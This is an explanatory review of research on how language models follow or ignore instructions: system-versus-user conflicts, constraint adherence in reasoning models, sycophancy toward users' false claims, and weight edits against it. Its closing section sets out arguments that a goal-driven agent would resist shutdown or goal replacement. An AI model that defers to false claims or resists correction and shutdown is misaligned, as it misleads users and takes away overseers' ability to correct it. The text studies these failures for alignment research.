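Dividing each difference by the variance gives a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 for x and 1/0.01 = 100 for y. The resulting direction separates the groups almost perfectly, because their averages along y are ten standard deviations apart. But the direction lies almost entirely along y, so adding seven units of it raises x by only 0.035, and the model's behaviour hardly changes. Adding seven units along x would raise x by 7, even though x predicts the outcome poorly.

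Tiwari and colleagues found the same gap between prediction and control for truthfulness. The gap is especially visible in steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three methods to find directions, and all three predicted the winner well, with accuracies of 0.81 to 0.97. Yet the directions were far from parallel, with an average cosine of 0.02 to 0.30 between any two. If many directions can predict the winner, we can't tell from accuracy alone which one to edit.

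The success of the averaged direction also calls for caution. At the same strength, it gave 39.5% compliance, while the four original directions gave between 11% and 26%. One explanation is that averaging keeps a shared signal for obeying the system and cancels what is specific to each conflict, as seemed to happen with the eleven categories of refusal. But the researchers tested every direction on all four conflicts, so a direction that affected only its own conflict would score poorly overall. The average would contain some of each direction and could affect all four conflicts even without a shared signal. Steering some of the other 37 conflicts with the same average would help decide between these explanations.

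The average also worked unevenly. It could make the model follow a system instruction to write plain English over a user's request for JSON, but it almost never worked when the instructions were swapped. A direction that represented only obedience to the system should work in both cases, so this one probably also contains a preference for plain text. Steering was similarly one-sided for tense, and some of the apparent successes were in the future tense, which the checking program counted as present. For lists and opening words, steering worked whichever instruction came from the system, which is better evidence that it can affect obedience itself.

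The steering experiment only hints at how steering affects competence, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues filtered out broken text but didn't run general benchmarks on the steered model. In one example, the unsteered model began with "Greetings", as the user had asked, and explained photosynthesis in about 400 words. The steered model began with "Hello", as the system message instructed, but its answer was worse. It said that it couldn't engage in conversation, then gave a much shorter explanation.

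Editing attention heads is another way to control the outcome, and it doesn't require a probe. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in which the lower-ranked instruction contributed more than the higher-ranked one to the first word of the response. In those heads, they amplified the higher-ranked instruction's contribution and reduced the lower-ranked one's. For example, if the higher-ranked instruction contributes 1 and the lower-ranked one 3, doubling the first and halving the second makes them 2 and 1.5.

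On one set of conflicts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, compliance on another set rose from 4.9% to 92.0%, while adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised it only to 31.7%. These models could follow the system message in most cases, and they had failed to because the user's instruction had more influence.

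However, Zeng and colleagues' method requires someone to specify in advance which text ranks higher and which text conflicts with it. The method also works for other rankings. The researchers tested prompts containing one instruction from a person of high status, such as a chief executive, and another from someone junior, such as an intern. When they used the same edit to favour the junior person, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the senior person fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

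## Following instructions while solving mathematics problems

A model can also ignore an instruction that is harmless and conflicts with nothing else in the prompt, such as a request to write the solution to an equation in lowercase letters. The model has no reason to refuse such a request, so a failure must come from a lack of either skill or ordinary obedience.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) measured such failures with a benchmark called MathIF. Each of its 420 prompts combines a mathematics problem with one to three constraints that a Python program can check. The problems range from primary school exercises to competition questions, and the constraints include avoiding commas, answering in Chinese, using exactly three bullet points and ending with a fixed phrase.

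Of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B followed instructions best, meeting every constraint in 50.71% of the prompts. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B did so in only 15.47%, although it solved about two thirds of the problems with or without constraints. The measure is strict, because missing one constraint out of three counts the same as missing all three. A model that met each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, would meet all three only 51% of the time. With partial credit for each prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 67%.

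### The claimed trade-off

Across the 23 models Fu and colleagues tested, those that solved more problems without constraints also tended to meet all the constraints more often, with a correlation of about 0.77. The five most accurate models all met the constraints more than 40% of the time. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is an exception to the pattern. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion that models that reason better often follow instructions worse.

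A trade-off within each model could still be hidden, because developers who train for better reasoning may also train more on following instructions. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They trained some versions to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows the percentage of MathIF prompts on which each version met every constraint, with its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks in brackets.

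| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement | Reinforcement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 (1.2) | 7.9 (4.2) | 7.9 (12.5) | 9.5 (14.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 (13.6) | 7.9 (23.1) | 7.6 (32.8) | 10.5 (28.4) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 (18.9) | 7.9 (14.4) | 7.1 (24.7) | 8.3 (24.9) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 (20.7) | 8.1 (29.1) | 8.6 (40.7) | 7.9 (32.6) |

Adherence fell in all twelve cases, and accuracy rose in eleven. But a score near 10% on 420 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the falls in Qwen2.5-7B are clearly larger than the noise. The other three models met all the constraints in at most 10% of prompts to begin with, so their adherence had little room to fall.

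Fu and colleagues also found that models followed instructions less well when their reasoning traces were longer. This could be an effect of difficulty, since hard problems lead to long traces and the models also followed instructions less well on hard problems. A better test is to make a model reason for longer about the same problems, which they did with a small distilled DeepSeek model by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop reasoning. The more often they did so, the fewer constraints it met.

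Their remaining evidence is that constraints lowered accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. They add that several models rarely solved a problem and met its constraints at once, but this would happen even without a trade-off between the two. DeepSeek Llama-8B, for example, solved 36% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints in 22% of them. If these were independent, it would do both 8% of the time, less often than it would only solve the problem (28%) or only meet the constraints (14%).

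### Forgetting, rewards and difficulty

One explanation for the fall in adherence is that the instruction loses influence as the trace grows. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the constraints at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59% of prompts, up from 44%, so it could have complied more often than it did. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 64%, but the experiment doesn't show whether the constraints or the interruption caused this. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead would have helped to separate the two.

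Reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, even without further training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step before answering IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions on general topics. Scores fell in 13 of 14 models, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The models also paid less attention to the words that stated the constraints while writing their answers. Some of that drop in attention probably occurs simply because attention weights add up to one, so a longer text spreads them more thinly.

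Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. When Li and colleagues read the responses, they found that reasoning often helped models meet precise requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when models added seemingly helpful extras, such as an English explanation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) attributes the loss of obedience to the reward. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a solution with commas gets the same reward as one without them, even when the user asked for no commas, so nothing in the reward preserves the obedient response. On this view, a small extra reward for obedience should prevent the loss. Xu's example is a method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning. It gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token above or below the requested length,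 so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The resulting models, called L1, learned to match the requested length without becoming less accurate.

Rewarding other constraints also seems to reduce competence only slightly. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve instruction following in three small models. Their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 0 to 1.4 points, and the largest loss on two other tests was 2.4 points. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one training run raised a mathematics score by 36 points and the IFEval score by 16. These results make it unlikely that better reasoning inherently reduces obedience. The reward explanation doesn't account for the effect of step-by-step prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights, so the reward and forgetting explanations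 may both be partly right.

A third possibility is that solving a problem under constraints is simply harder. Two of Fu and colleagues' results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. When a prompt contained more constraints, models met about the same share of them or a larger one. Models that obeyed more often also didn't consistently lose more accuracy. Qwen3-32B met all the constraints in 44% of prompts and lost under three points of accuracy, while DeepSeek Llama-8B met them all in 22% and lost 23 points. A direct test would let the model solve the problem first, then ask it to reformat the solution in a second message. If it could do both in turn, the difficulty would lie in combining them.

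### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control how a model reasons, for example to make its reasoning trace easier to check. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each question came with one instruction about the trace, such as to reason in French or in capital letters. On average, the models followed the instruction 15.6% of the time.

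In the comparison condition, the models had to write out their reasoning in the main response instead of the trace, under the same instructions, and compliance rose to 57.3%. When asked for JSON, no model ever used it in its trace, but GPT-OSS-120B used it in 75% of its main responses. So inability to write JSON doesn't explain the failure in the traces. But working out a solution in JSON may still be harder than presenting one already worked out in the trace.

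Compliance also varied greatly between instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language but never in capital letters. A model equally willing to follow every instruction would show this gap only if some instructions were much harder than others to carry out inside a reasoning trace.

Kwon and colleagues report that compliance was lower on harder sets of questions, and that the correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78. The correlation stayed positive when they controlled for the length of the reasoning, which suggests that length isn't the only cause. However, the estimates are rough because there were only five data points per model, one for each source of questions.

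They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on traces rewritten to obey the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. A later experiment suggests that the training method, rather than a trade-off between compliance and accuracy, caused most of the loss.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes as little of each reasoning trace as possible. If the model is told to reason in Chinese but begins in English, an editing program replaces the first wrong words with Chinese ones, and the model continues from there. If it goes wrong again, the program corrects it again. Training then teaches the model only the corrected pieces, which average fewer than two tokens, while a separate penalty discourages changes to the rest. The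 table shows three versions of Qwen3-32B. For "new edits", the program kept correcting fresh traces as the model improved, and for "fixed edits", it corrected one batch in advance.

| Measure (%) | Original | Fixed edits | New edits | Imitation of GPT traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonIF compliance | 13 | 87 | 97 | 92 |
| Compliance with unseen kinds of instruction | 2 | 68 | 34 | 63 |
| Olympiad-level mathematics | 61 | 57 | 59 | 43 |

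The version that imitated whole traces and the one trained on new edits were about equally obedient on ReasonIF, but the first lost 18 points in mathematics and the second lost only two. A developer can therefore train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning with little loss of competence, at least on problems that come without such an instruction. Yakovleva and colleagues removed the reasoning instructions before testing mathematics, so these scores don't measure how well the model solves hard problems while obeying.

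The results for unseen instructions are harder to interpret. The version with the highest compliance on ReasonIF transferred the least, and its score varied by about nine points between training runs. High compliance with familiar instructions evidently predicts general obedience poorly. But a rise from 2% to 68% on unseen instructions is too large to dismiss and suggests training can change something more general than compliance with the trained constraints.

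### Newer models

MathIF's 23 models all date from May 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe current models. Other tests show improvement, although their scores aren't comparable with MathIF's. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted between 660 and 1,330 broken instructions per model. GPT-5 broke substantially fewer than two older reasoning models, o4-mini (812) and DeepSeek-R1 (1,061).

A model that improves on a familiar test may not get better at following new instructions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new checkable constraints for *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* and found that most models did poorly on them because the models had overfitted to the small set used in existing benchmarks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded meeting constraints helped considerably.

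### Acting against a task's usual aim

Constraints in MathIF leave the main task unchanged. Farajidizaji and Raina instead told Qwen3.5 models to do something that defeats a task's usual aim, such as choosing a wrong option. Their failure rate is how often a model still gives the normal answer, counting only the items it can solve. Otherwise, a model could seem obedient just because it couldn't find the normal answer. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model could solve only 5.9% of one set of arithmetic problems. When told to double its answers, it gave the undoubled answer on 3.7% of the whole set, but on 21.5% of the problems it could solve.

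On reading-comprehension questions for schoolchildren, the failure rate changed much more with size than accuracy did.

| Parameters (billions) | Normal accuracy (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70.2 | 95.7 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 98.0 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 80.7 |
| 9 | 92.8 | 25.1 |
| 27 | 95.0 | 4.2 |

Each question had four options, so a model choosing at random would have a failure rate of 25%. The 9-billion-parameter model did no better than chance on average. Most of the time it no longer gave its usual answer, but the failure rate alone doesn't show that it was deliberately avoiding the right option. The largest model's failure rate of 4.2% is much stronger evidence of obedience. For sentiment, which has only two labels, the chance level is 50%.

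Model size predicted instruction-following less reliably in MathIF, where Qwen3-4B met all the constraints slightly more often than a distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. Those two models were also trained differently, whereas Farajidizaji and Raina compared models from one family with reasoning switched off. But even within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse on MathIF than the 4-billion one, and the 32-billion one did worse than the 14-billion one.

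### Features for particular instructions

If obedience had its own component, strengthening that component should make a model follow many different instructions. Researchers have mostly strengthened the effect of one instruction at a time. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, steered models towards following instructions by adding a vector to the residual stream. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of steering controls the output without explaining how the model follows the instruction.

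He et al. used sparse autoencoders to look for features involved in following instructions. They compared the same text with and without an instruction, such as to translate it into French, and scored each feature by how often the instruction activated it. A vector taken from a single wording barely worked when they reworded the instruction, so they used six wordings, some in other languages. They then added the 15 highest-scoring features to the model's activations. When the instruction came after the text, the steered model complied fully 23% of the time and at least partially 64% of the time.

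These features seem to represent what an instruction asks for, rather than a willingness to do it. One of the translation features was also active on a sentence reporting that someone had translated a speech from Yiddish to Hebrew, which contains no instruction. Strengthening that feature may lead to a translation just by making the topic of translation more prominent. He and colleagues also tested only instructions about keywords, summaries and translation, and used separate features for each.

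### An adjustable level of adherence

*DIAL* (2026) presents a more general tool, which lets a user set how strongly a model follows an instruction. Its training starts from two predictions of the next token, one made without the instruction and one with it. If these give a token t the probabilities p₀(t) and p₁(t), the target probability at level α is proportional to

p₀(t)^(1−α) · p₁(t)^α.

At α = 1, the target is the ordinary response to the instruction. Lower values weaken the instruction's influence, and higher values exaggerate it. Suppose the next word can only be "thou" or "you", and an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thou" from 20% to 80%. The target probability of "thou" is then 50% at α = 0.5 and about 98% at α = 2.

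Calculating both predictions for every token is slow, so the researchers trained a small add-on network to approximate the result. It takes the instruction and the chosen level as input, then edits the residual stream at one layer while the model's weights stay fixed. One add-on per model can handle many instructions, including ones with new wording.

The control works well for style. On seven personas left out of training, such as being humorous, Gemma-2-9B's average score for expressing the persona rose from 12 out of 100 without the instruction to 76 at α = 1 and 91 at α = 2. The control was less effective for checkable instructions. On IFEval, the same model passed 53.8% of prompts with the add-on alone at α = 2, 72.8% with the instruction in the prompt, and 77.4% with both.

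Strengthening an instruction's general influence didn't always make the model more obedient. In Qwen2.5-7B, combining the prompt with the add-on at α = 2 lowered the pass rate from 72.3% to 70.1%. The model became better at following instructions about particular words or positions but worse at following instructions about the whole response, such as its length. High settings can also make responses less coherent. The main experiments measured adherence, fluency and speed, so they don't show how much the add-on reduces mathematical or factual competence.

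DIAL uses one network for many instructions, but it doesn't isolate a general willingness to obey. The network computes each edit from the text of a particular instruction, so increasing α strengthens the effect of that instruction, not obedience in general. Behavioural evidence also suggests that instruction-following consists of several partly separate abilities. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance with 21 constraints varied widely between constraints and between models, though differences in difficulty could explain some of this variation.

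A more direct search would compute a direction from examples of obeyed and ignored instructions of a few kinds, such as letter case and length, and then steer with it on unrelated kinds, such as language. If the direction represented willingness to obey, adding it should make the model more likely to follow any instruction in the prompt and change little when the prompt contained none. The features in SAIF would fail the second condition, because they push a model towards translating even when nobody has asked it to.

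## Deferring to a user's false claims

A user can change a model's answer by stating a belief, without giving an instruction. When someone adds "I believe the answer is B" to a physics question, a model that would have chosen D may choose B. Many researchers explain this sycophancy as approval-seeking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) describes how training could produce it. If human raters prefer responses that match their premises, a model trained to predict their ratings can learn to score agreement highly. Optimising a chat model for high predicted ratings may then make it agree with more false claims.

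On this account, removing sycophancy should do little harm to a model's competence, because a model can know physics without trying to please anyone. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is part of a more useful ability, in-context updating. This means revising an answer because of information given in the conversation, as a model does when it corrects itself after reading a search result. They think a sycophantic model does the same thing but gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claim.

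Whether a model should defer to a claim depends on the source's reliability and the model's confidence in its own answer, which matters for anyone editing the model. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model assigns its own answer 18 times the probability of option B. A source that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, now names B. The source would name B 90% of the time if B were correct, but only 1.1% of the time if the model's answer were correct. The claim therefore favours B by a factor of 81, which exceeds 18, so the model should switch. If the source were a user who is right half the time, the factor would be only 9, and the model should keep its answer.

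A sycophantic model might give the user's claim a factor of 36 and switch its answer anyway. An edit that replaced every such factor with its square root would cut 36 to 6 and stop the sycophancy, but it would also cut the reliable source's factor from 81 to 9, and the model would then reject that source.

### Experts, tools and users

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. They kept the claim the same and varied its source.

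The models followed false claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than false claims from the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer switched to the source's option more often than the user's. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that three open models likewise followed wrong medical hints more readily as the speaker's apparent authority increased.

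Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when the user passed it on from a friend or another uncredentialed person. Approval-seeking could explain this, but so could the wording, since a user who reports a friend's claim hasn't endorsed it.

To test more directly whether the models were seeking approval, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models hadn't ignored who would see the answer. A control task tested whether they could act on this information by offering two choices, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply.

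This is good evidence against the idea that models flatter strategically when the user is watching. It is weaker evidence about where sycophancy comes from, because training for approval could leave models with a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on the audience. In both conditions, the researchers also told the models that only factual correctness would count. The two explanations are compatible, since training for approval may be why models give users' claims too much weight when they update.

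If models weigh a claim against what they already know, they should yield more when they are unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied, then suggested a wrong option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time if its answers had never varied and 77% if they had. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 22%. Uncertainty doesn't explain all the switching, because even when their answers had never varied, the models switched 10 to 29% of the time on average, depending on the dataset.

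### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

A model can score well on a sycophancy test because it judges claims well or because it rarely changes its answer. To distinguish these, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source endorse the right answer. Over an equal mix of the original and added questions, Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

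Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored the credible source in almost three quarters of cases. Some of this may be reasonable caution, because in most of these prompts the "source" was only a one-sentence claim about what a textbook or professor had said, which the model couldn't check.

Differences between models could also reflect how confident each one is in its own answers, so the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy within each model. They used system prompts that warned only about agreeing with the user, and in two open models they also used steering. The models became less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow credible sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones, though these figures come from only a few models and methods.

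### Deleting a thousand weights

The open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also allowed a test of whether the two behaviours share machinery. For each model, Shapira and colleagues collected 512 examples in which it had abandoned a correct answer, either because the user suggested a wrong one or because the user doubted the right one. They then scored every eligible weight w much as Wei and colleagues had done for refusal, but kept the sign:

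−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the model's error on the sycophantic reply. Deleting a weight with a positive score should make that reply less likely, and deleting one with a negative score should make it more likely.

To protect ordinary answers, they computed the same quantity on 512 other examples, half of them factual questions with no one's opinion attached and half general instructions. They ignored the sign this time because a large change in either direction would be unwelcome. In each weight matrix, they set aside the 0.005% of weights that mattered most for these examples. From the rest, they deleted the 1,000 weights ranked highest for sycophancy, or about one in ten million. Neither set of examples included a claim from an expert, a reference work or a tool.

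| Measure (%) | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to the user, new questions | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Yields to pushback after answering | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 57.7 | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA | 62.4 | 61.6 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 85.0 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 64.0 | 64.6 | 40.9 | 37.2 |

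Sycophancy fell by at least a third on these measures, including on kinds of pushback the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights. Deleting 1,000 other weights of similar size and location barely changed it. Llama's benchmark scores fell little if at all. Qwen's are a little less reassuring, because it lost 3.6 points on MMLU, compared with only 0.4 after the random deletion.

A system prompt that asked Llama to avoid being overly agreeable reduced sycophancy further, to 21.8% on the first measure, but lowered the MMLU score from 57.0 to 35.9. A developer who compared the two methods on benchmarks would reject the prompt and conclude that the deletion had no side effects.

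### The loss that benchmarks missed

The edited models had also become worse at accepting corrections. When Llama's first answer was wrong and a reliable source named the right one, the log-odds of the right answer rose by an average of 6.14 before the edit and 2.86 after it. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) If the right answer started with a probability of 1%, the original shift would raise it to 82%, but the new one only to 15%. In Qwen, the shift towards the right answer fell by a quarter.

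The edit weakened the user's influence about as much as a reliable source's. In Llama, it reduced the effect of a false claim by 35% when the user made it and by 40% when a reliable source did. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 36%. A selective edit would have left the reliable source's influence mostly intact.

MMLU can't detect this loss because its questions don't include anyone's opinion about the answer. A model could stop accepting corrections altogether and get the same score. Reading comprehension tests do require information from the prompt, but the passage doesn't usually contradict an answer the model would already give. The researchers also found that the models could still learn the meanings of made-up labels from examples. The edit had therefore damaged the acceptance of claims about the answer rather than the use of context in general, and only a test with such claims could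 reveal that. General benchmarks similarly missed the damage to recognising harm caused by deleting refusal weights.

The edited models would correct fewer of their mistakes than before when a reliable source was available. For a user, this is a loss of competence, even if the models hadn't forgotten any facts.

### How much the two behaviours share

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were among those originally chosen for sycophancy. The overlap could not be expected to reach 100%, because rerunning the sycophancy selection on fresh examples reproduced only 70% of the original weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama. Weights chosen for recalling trivia overlapped with the sycophancy weights by about 1%.

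An overlap of a third is far above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 weights out of billions would share almost none. But the shared weights could partly make the model adopt whichever option the prompt endorses, which is simpler than updating. Both selections used multiple-choice prompts in which someone commented on a particular option. The trivia questions had no options and no added claims, so that control can't rule this out.

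*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against simple copying. It identifies attention heads in the same Llama model that carry a user's opinion to the point where the model answers. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, but only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" This smaller overlap may be why deleting the 1,000 weights in Llama reduced the influence of a user who questioned a correct answer by only 11%.

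Chen and colleagues removed most of Llama's sycophancy by disabling a few of these heads, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They didn't test whether the model still accepted corrections from reliable sources, so their edit, too, could have made it less likely to accept them.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register a user's error and go along with it. Silencing attention heads that carry a signal for false statements raised sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy moved only from 69% to 70%. These findings could fit the updating explanation, since a model might register that a claim contradicts what it has learned and still give more weight to what the user says.

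The main gap in the deletion experiment is that nobody tried to protect useful updating. The method spares whatever the protected examples contain, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately left out corrections from reliable sources to test for side effects. The result therefore shows that an edit can damage updating if its designers don't protect it, but not that every edit against sycophancy must. Adding corrections to the protected examples would be a simple test, and most of the sycophancy weights weren't in the reliable-source set anyway.

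Llama may also be an unusually hard case. Even before the edit, a user's false claim shifted its log-odds almost as much as a reliable source's did (5.59 against 6.49). A model that distinguishes more sharply between users and reliable sources might have more separate mechanisms for handling them.

### Flattery and agreement with true claims

The deletion didn't make the models less flattering. A measure of positive feedback on users' mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, likewise found that sycophantic agreement and praise lie along different directions, and that steering could change one without the other. So "sycophancy" probably covers several dispositions, and the link to updating applies only to factual claims.

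Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that steering can separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. In Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), however, a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. The usual test would not have revealed this drop, because it presents only the false side of each factual question, which the model already rejected. These studies used different models and data, and Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that even the separation between factual and opinion sycophancy varies from one model to another.

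### Keeping corrections while reducing sycophancy

Training against sycophancy often has the same side effect as deleting weights. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected using a reference note also fell, by 54 points.

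The trade-off did not always appear. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training made Llama both more resistant to pressure and better at using evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained models for both goals at once, both improved in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, which is encouraging but does not make the method reliable.

Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off partly to the similarity between two internal directions, one for yielding to pressure and one for updating on evidence, with cosines of around 0.6. But they computed both directions by comparing conversations with and without a follow-up message, so any two follow-up messages might produce some similarity. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) withdrew a comparable measurement after finding that randomly shuffled labels gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9.

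Lee also found that the trade-off depends on how much a model can write before giving its final answer. After pushback that contained no new information, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones when limited to 96 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

The internal evidence also depended on reply length. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then applied it to right answers. With short replies, the probe helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, even after accounting for the model's confidence. With long replies, it did not improve the prediction. This suggests that a single tendency to change answers governs both correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones when the model can't work through the question, but not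 when it can.

This matters for the study by Shapira and colleagues, because their behavioural prompts asked only for the option letter, so they may have measured the behaviours under the conditions where they are most closely linked. However, Lee's pushback included no evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that longer replies would help a model distinguish good sources from bad ones. The 2025 study *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* hints that they might. In it, models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47% of valid corrections, while models trained to reason about the user's claim accepted 65 to 80%.

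### Measuring epistemic deference

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure epistemic deference, meaning how far the support a model expresses for a claim follows the user's apparent stance. Other models estimate the probability v that the user seems to give the claim, and the probability c that the reply expresses. For each claim, the researchers then fit the line

logit(c) = a + b × logit(v),

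where logit means log-odds. The score is the average slope b, multiplied by 100. With a score of 20, a model that expresses 50% confidence to an undecided user would express about 61% to a user who seems 90% sure.

In August 2026, leading models' scores for deferring to false claims in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Scores were higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on it, with Claude Fable 5 at 19 and GLM-5.2 at 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so the increase isn't just harmless cooperation. A model may dispute a claim when someone asks about it but fail to challenge it when following an instruction.

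The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, because changing one's mind in response to evidence isn't sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, counting a shift towards the user as sycophantic only if it makes the reply less faithful to the evidence. But a test that leaves out new evidence can't show whether a model would respond to it. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid model could score well, and the results for Opus 5 suggest this is a practical concern.

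It would also help to measure a second slope, using prompts that do supply good evidence. A model with good judgement should have a low slope without evidence and a high one with it. The adoption rates for the two Claude models show how much this could change a ranking. Sonnet 5 was far more sycophantic than Opus 5, but it also distinguished more sharply between credible sources and users' unsupported opinions. It followed the sources 20 percentage points more often than it followed users, while the gap for Opus 5 was only 6 points.

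## Accepting correction and shutdown

A model that ignores a reliable source may give a wrong answer. One that ignores an authorised order to stop could do far more damage, because shutting a system down is how people limit the harm from its other faults. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the term, expect four things of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
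- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

Theorists disagree about whether competence leads an agent to accept correction. Soares, Yudkowsky and their coauthors argue that a competent agent has reasons to resist correction, so developers must add deference and maintain it. Others argue that a competent agent would defer because it knows it may be wrong about what people want.

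### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Suppose an agent picks the actions it expects to score highest on a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent can't raise that score after a shutdown, so plans in which it keeps running usually score higher. Similarly, if the programmers replace U with another function, the agent's later actions will serve the new function, and the result will usually score lower on U. The argument holds even if the agent has no fear of death and understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it still chooses by U.

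On this view, competence works against deference because a better planner will find more ways to avoid interruption. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have many goals, and one could be to respect people's wishes. Staying switched on might then serve some of its goals while being a bad choice given all of them. That is correct, but respect for people's wishes is itself a disposition that developers would still have to instill.

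### Rewarding an agent for stopping

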